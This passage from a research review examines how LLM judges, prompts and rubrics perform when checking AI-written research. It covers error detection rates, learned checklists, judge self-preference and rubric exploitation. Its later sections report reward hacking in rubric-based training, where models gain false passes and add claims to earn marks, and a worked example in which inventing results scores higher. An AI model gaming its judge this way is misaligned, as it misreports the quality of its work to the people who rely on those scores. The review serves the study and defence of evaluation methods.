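For most reviewers, the 471-word prompt produced most of this improvement. With that prompt, GPT-5.5 found nearly as many errors as Skepthical, the team's system of several models and enforced checks (68.9% against 70.6% in astrophysics, and 76.1% against 76.7% in machine learning). But its flags on clean papers were wrong 17.1% of the time in astrophysics and 21.4% in machine learning, compared with 2.8% and 4.0% for Skepthical. In astrophysics, the extra false alarms from the 471-word prompt were mostly about mathematics, and the detailed instructions on how to check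 brought the false-alarm rate back down. In machine learning, those instructions lowered the rate for GPT-5.5 and Claude Code, but not for Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The false-positive rate can rise even when the number of false alarms falls. On the clean machine-learning papers, GPT-5.5 raised 131 flags with the shortest prompt, of which 12 (9.2%) were wrong, and 69 with the longest, of which 9 (13.0%) were wrong. The rate rose because the long prompt roughly halved the number of general criticisms, which are rarely wrong.

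A more detailed prompt could also make a model worse at finding one type of error. GPT-5.5 found 90.5% of the mathematical errors in astrophysics with the 471-word prompt and 75.6% with the longest. A short list of errors can also make a model more likely to miss those it leaves out. The 471-word prompt did not mention typos or broken references, and Gemini's detection of general errors in astrophysics, which include both, fell from 26.7% to 11.1%. Each percentage is based on about 45 errors, so the exact changes are uncertain.

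The prompt also changed how the judge used its tools. Claude Code could run Python, but with the shortest prompt it read each astrophysics paper and replied without writing any multi-line scripts to check it. With the longest prompt, it wrote and ran 21 such scripts. A designer who gives a judge tools therefore also needs to tell it when to use them.

These gains are probably larger than they would be on real papers, because both longer prompts name the types of error that Zubeldia and colleagues had planted. Someone who checks AI-written research doesn't know in advance which errors it contains. Neither prompt lists mismatches between paper and code, the most common integrity failure in the benchmark by Lee and colleagues, and a judge without the code could not have checked for them anyway.

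### Checklists learned from past reviews

Rubric writers can learn items from the problems that reviewers have raised before, instead of guessing them. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, did this with reviews from NeurIPS 2021 and ICLR 2022. A language model split each review into separate claims and kept those that could be checked against the reviewed paper alone. The method then grouped similar claims into a tree that runs from broad questions to very specific ones. Cutting the tree near the broad end gives a short list of items, such as whether the baselines are adequate, while cutting it near the specific end gives thousands, such as whether the paper reports results on a particular dataset.

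The model found fewer problems when it had a longer checklist. Liu and colleagues took 32 points that human reviewers had raised about 16 papers and counted how many the model also found when given each paper and a NeurIPS checklist.

| Items on the checklist | Human points the model also found |
|---|---|
| 50 | 96.9% |
| 100 | 93.8% |
| 500 | 68.8% |
| 1,000 | 56.2% |
| 6,000 | 21.9% |

The sample is small, and the longer lists also have narrower items, so length alone may not be the cause. The test compares lists with each other, so it doesn't show how many points the model would have found without a list.

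To choose the number of items, Liu and colleagues compared how often two reviewers raised the same item when they reviewed the same paper and when they reviewed different papers. With 100 items from NeurIPS, 16.2% of a reviewer's checkable claims fell under an item that another reviewer of the same paper had raised, compared with 6.1% for a reviewer of a different paper. The gap was largest at 100 items for both conferences. Very broad items match by chance, because almost every paper draws some complaint about baselines, and very narrow items rarely match at all.

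Liu and colleagues then tested the lists on language models acting as reviewers, which scored 30 papers from each conference. They measured error against the average score from nearly 50 such reviewers working without a list. For a committee of three, the 100-item list reduced the squared error by 58% on the NeurIPS papers and 21% on the ICLR papers.

A shared list makes reviewers agree but can also push them all in the same direction, so the gain depends on the size of the committee. As with any panel that shares a bias, the expected squared error for N independent reviewers is

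v/N + b²

where v is the variance of one reviewer's score and b is the shared bias. Without a list, v was 0.82 on the NeurIPS papers and b was zero by definition. With the 100-item list, the published errors imply a v of about 0.15 and a b² of about 0.06. Three reviewers with the list therefore have an error of about 0.11, against 0.27 without it. At around ten reviewers the advantage disappears.

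The simulation may favour the checklists. Each simulated reviewer without a list looked at only one branch of the same tree, so the design built in the narrow attention that a list corrects. Liu and colleagues did this to imitate human reviewers, who also notice only a small share of a paper's problems. They estimate that one NeurIPS reviewer raises about 6% of the issues that the whole pool of reviewers would eventually raise.

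A study with 20 people supports the result. Each person ranked two sets of three NeurIPS papers, one set with the 100-item list that a model had already filled in. Participants disagreed with NeurIPS on the order of 48% of the pairs without the list, which is about what guessing would give, and 22% with it. The list evidently helped people who had little time, but the study is small, and the papers were chosen because their scores clearly differed.

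In both tests, success meant agreeing with other reviewers. A checklist that brings scores closer to the average of a large committee makes the decision depend less on who happens to review the paper, but the decision could still be wrong because the whole committee could miss the same flaw. Checklist items learned from past reviews of human-written papers may also omit failures common in AI-written ones, such as claims of experiments that were never run.

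### Whether the items capture soundness

The rubrics of Lee and colleagues are the best test so far of whether items written in advance can capture what an expert wants from AI-written research. Claude Opus 5 drafted the rubrics, and scientists made 112 edits, some of which show why a model's draft is not enough. One draft item asked whether a method's motivation came from published work on the same kind of method. The scientist widened this to physics, chemistry and applied mathematics, because a well-motivated paper could have failed under the original wording. Another draft item required improvement on a "vast majority" of five test functions without giving a number. The revised version requires a substantial speed-up on at least four and defines how large the speed-up must be.

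The scientists later commented on three anonymised follow-ups to each original paper. The table compares the points they made with the rubrics and the judge's verdicts, and its last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Question | Points | Covered by the rubric | Verdict matched, if covered | Covered and matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the paper meet its goal? | 41 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
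| What are its major weaknesses? | 133 | 94% | 83% | 78% |
| Is it near the original in quality and impact? | 73 | 75% | 64% | 48% |

Agreement was lower the further the questions were from the conditions the scientists had set. The estimate in the last row is also imprecise, with a 95% interval of 50% to 80% for the share of matching verdicts.

Some of the missed points are hard to write as rubric items, such as one scientist's complaint that the papers did not tell a story or guide the reader through the findings. In another case, the rubric covered the point and the judge still missed it. Two items concerned how a paper used earlier work, and the judge rated both highly because the paper compared its method with several others. The scientist objected that the comparisons only summarised the earlier work and never explained why the new method was designed as it was. The judge had confirmed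 that the comparisons were there without assessing the argument they were supposed to support.

The judge in this test had the code and the execution logs. It needed them to check many of the rubric's conditions about what the agent did, such as whether every number in the paper traces to a log entry. The results therefore support giving an expert's rubric to a judge that can inspect the work, but they don't show that the rubric would make a text-only judge reliable.

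A rubric like this also takes a lot of expert time and fits only one research direction. Lee and colleagues needed ten scientists for 15 problems. When an AI system chooses its own question, nobody has set conditions for the answer in advance, so only a general rubric is available.

### Self-preference when marking items

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) found in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* that judges still favour their own model's work when they grade narrow items, even though a question with a definite answer seems to leave little room for preference. They looked only at items that an output had failed, and divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passed its own model's outputs by the rate at which it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. If a judge wrongly passes 15% of its own model's failed items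 and 10% of the other models', the ratio is 1.5.

The items came from three benchmarks. For instruction-following, such as writing without commas, a program can check the answer. For programming, each item is a hidden test that the code must pass. Medical chat has no answer key, so the majority vote of five models served as the correct mark.

| Judge | Instructions | Programming | Medical chat |
|---|---|---|---|
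| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.30 | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |

On instructions, the ratio was clearly above 1 for only two of the 12 judges tested, and GPT-5's 1.47 could easily be due to chance. On programming, most judges showed the effect. GPT-5's ratio there was 20, partly because the denominator was very small. GPT-5 judged 97% of the programming items correctly, so it can rarely have passed other models' failures.

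The programming result may reflect misunderstanding rather than favouritism, the same problem that Roytburg and colleagues found in earlier studies of self-preference. Pombal and colleagues say the effect remains after they adjust for task difficulty and judge quality, but neither adjustment would fully rule out misunderstanding, because a task that is easy for most models can still confuse one of them. Either way, the judge passes its own model's mistakes more readily than those of other models.

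Comparing two outputs side by side produced much more self-preference than marking rubric items did, which favours rubrics. Marking items one at a time produced slightly more self-preference than marking them all together, but Peng and colleagues found that marking them singly was safer for accuracy on long records. A panel of five model families reduced the bias without removing it. In medical chat, GPT-5 still overrated its own answers by about 4 points relative to the panel. Items about communication were more prone to self-preference than items about accuracy, so a rubric for verifying research may be less affected than one that also covers presentation.

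### Writing to satisfy the rubric

A generator can also satisfy the wording of a rubric item without doing what the item's author intended. Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, measured this for general chatbot rubrics. One model saw an item and wrote an answer designed to score highly on it while violating its purpose. A judge scored the answer, and a third model decided whether it was a genuine success or an exploit, without knowing the score or the strategy. With rubrics from the paper's own method, 46.4% of the attempts scored highly and were judged to be exploits.

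Roy and colleagues then edited the items, for example by adding clauses about what not to reward or capping the score when something essential is missing. The success rate fell to 36.0%, and agreement between judges hardly changed. They also compared rubrics from six methods. The rubrics that judges agreed on most were not the hardest to exploit, so high agreement doesn't mean that a rubric is safe.

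The risk grows when developers train a generator on rubric scores, because training reinforces whatever earns a pass. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and science questions. The score was the weighted share of rubric items a judge marked as met. The judge was GPT-4o-mini in some runs and GPT-OSS-120B in others. GPT-4o-mini agreed with a panel of three stronger models on 83% of medical items and 76% of science items, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel on 92% of both.

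At regular intervals, Mahmoud and colleagues took the items that the judge had newly marked as met and calculated the share that all three panel models rejected.

| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Some of these false passes would have appeared without any exploitation, because a judge's verdict on a borderline item sometimes switches from fail to pass by chance. The rise in false passes during training is therefore better evidence of exploitation than their level. On a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini improved until step 200 but had lost a quarter of that gain by step 450, even though its training score kept rising.

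The two judges failed in similar ways. In 36% of the false passes, the rubric item had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In 35%, the judge credited something the answer had not stated, and in 29% it accepted a related point in place of the required one. Any of these errors could let an AI-written paper wrongly pass. For example, if an item requires several training runs and a report of how much they varied, a paper that mentions only the runs might still pass.

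A stronger judge did not fully solve the problem. In one run with it, strong models that used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, but those without the rubric preferred the untrained model's. Training had made the answers more complete but less factually correct, relevant and concise. Many rubric items rewarded the presence of some content, so the model could gain marks by adding claims, and the rubric did not penalise every new mistake.

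Suppose a rubric for research papers has ten equally weighted items. Eight check whether the paper contains something, such as a baseline, a limitations section or an error estimate, and two check whether the results are genuine. A paper with all eight features and invented results scores 80%, while an honest paper with only five of the features scores 70%. If a developer uses this score to train a model to do research, the model loses fewer points by inventing results than by leaving out three of the features.

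*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar pattern in training for clinical consultation. The model's score rose while it did worse on criteria that the training had not used, and it wrote four times as much as before. However, two outside judges preferred the trained model in dialogue and writing, though they disagreed about the effect on science answers. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, also found that some aspects of quality fell while the total score rose, and that training favoured the aspects with the most rubric items.

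None of these experiments trained a model to write research papers. The agents in the benchmark by Lee and colleagues had every rubric condition in advance, though no training on the rubrics, and still failed most of the integrity checks. Knowing the wording was therefore not enough to satisfy a judge with the code and logs. A text-only judge would be easier to exploit, because it can credit an experiment based only on the paper's description. Even without training, revising a draft until a simulated reviewer passes it creates the same pressure to exploit the judge.

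Developers can watch for the problem by keeping some items out of training, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* did. Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no second judge. They had the model answer questions with the rubric in view, then measured how likely it would have been to give the same answers without it. This likelihood closely followed the panel's scores. With the weaker judge, it stopped improving midway through training while the training score kept rising. But the panel used the same rubric, so the likelihood can reveal when a model has begun to exploit its judge, but not when the rubric omits something important.
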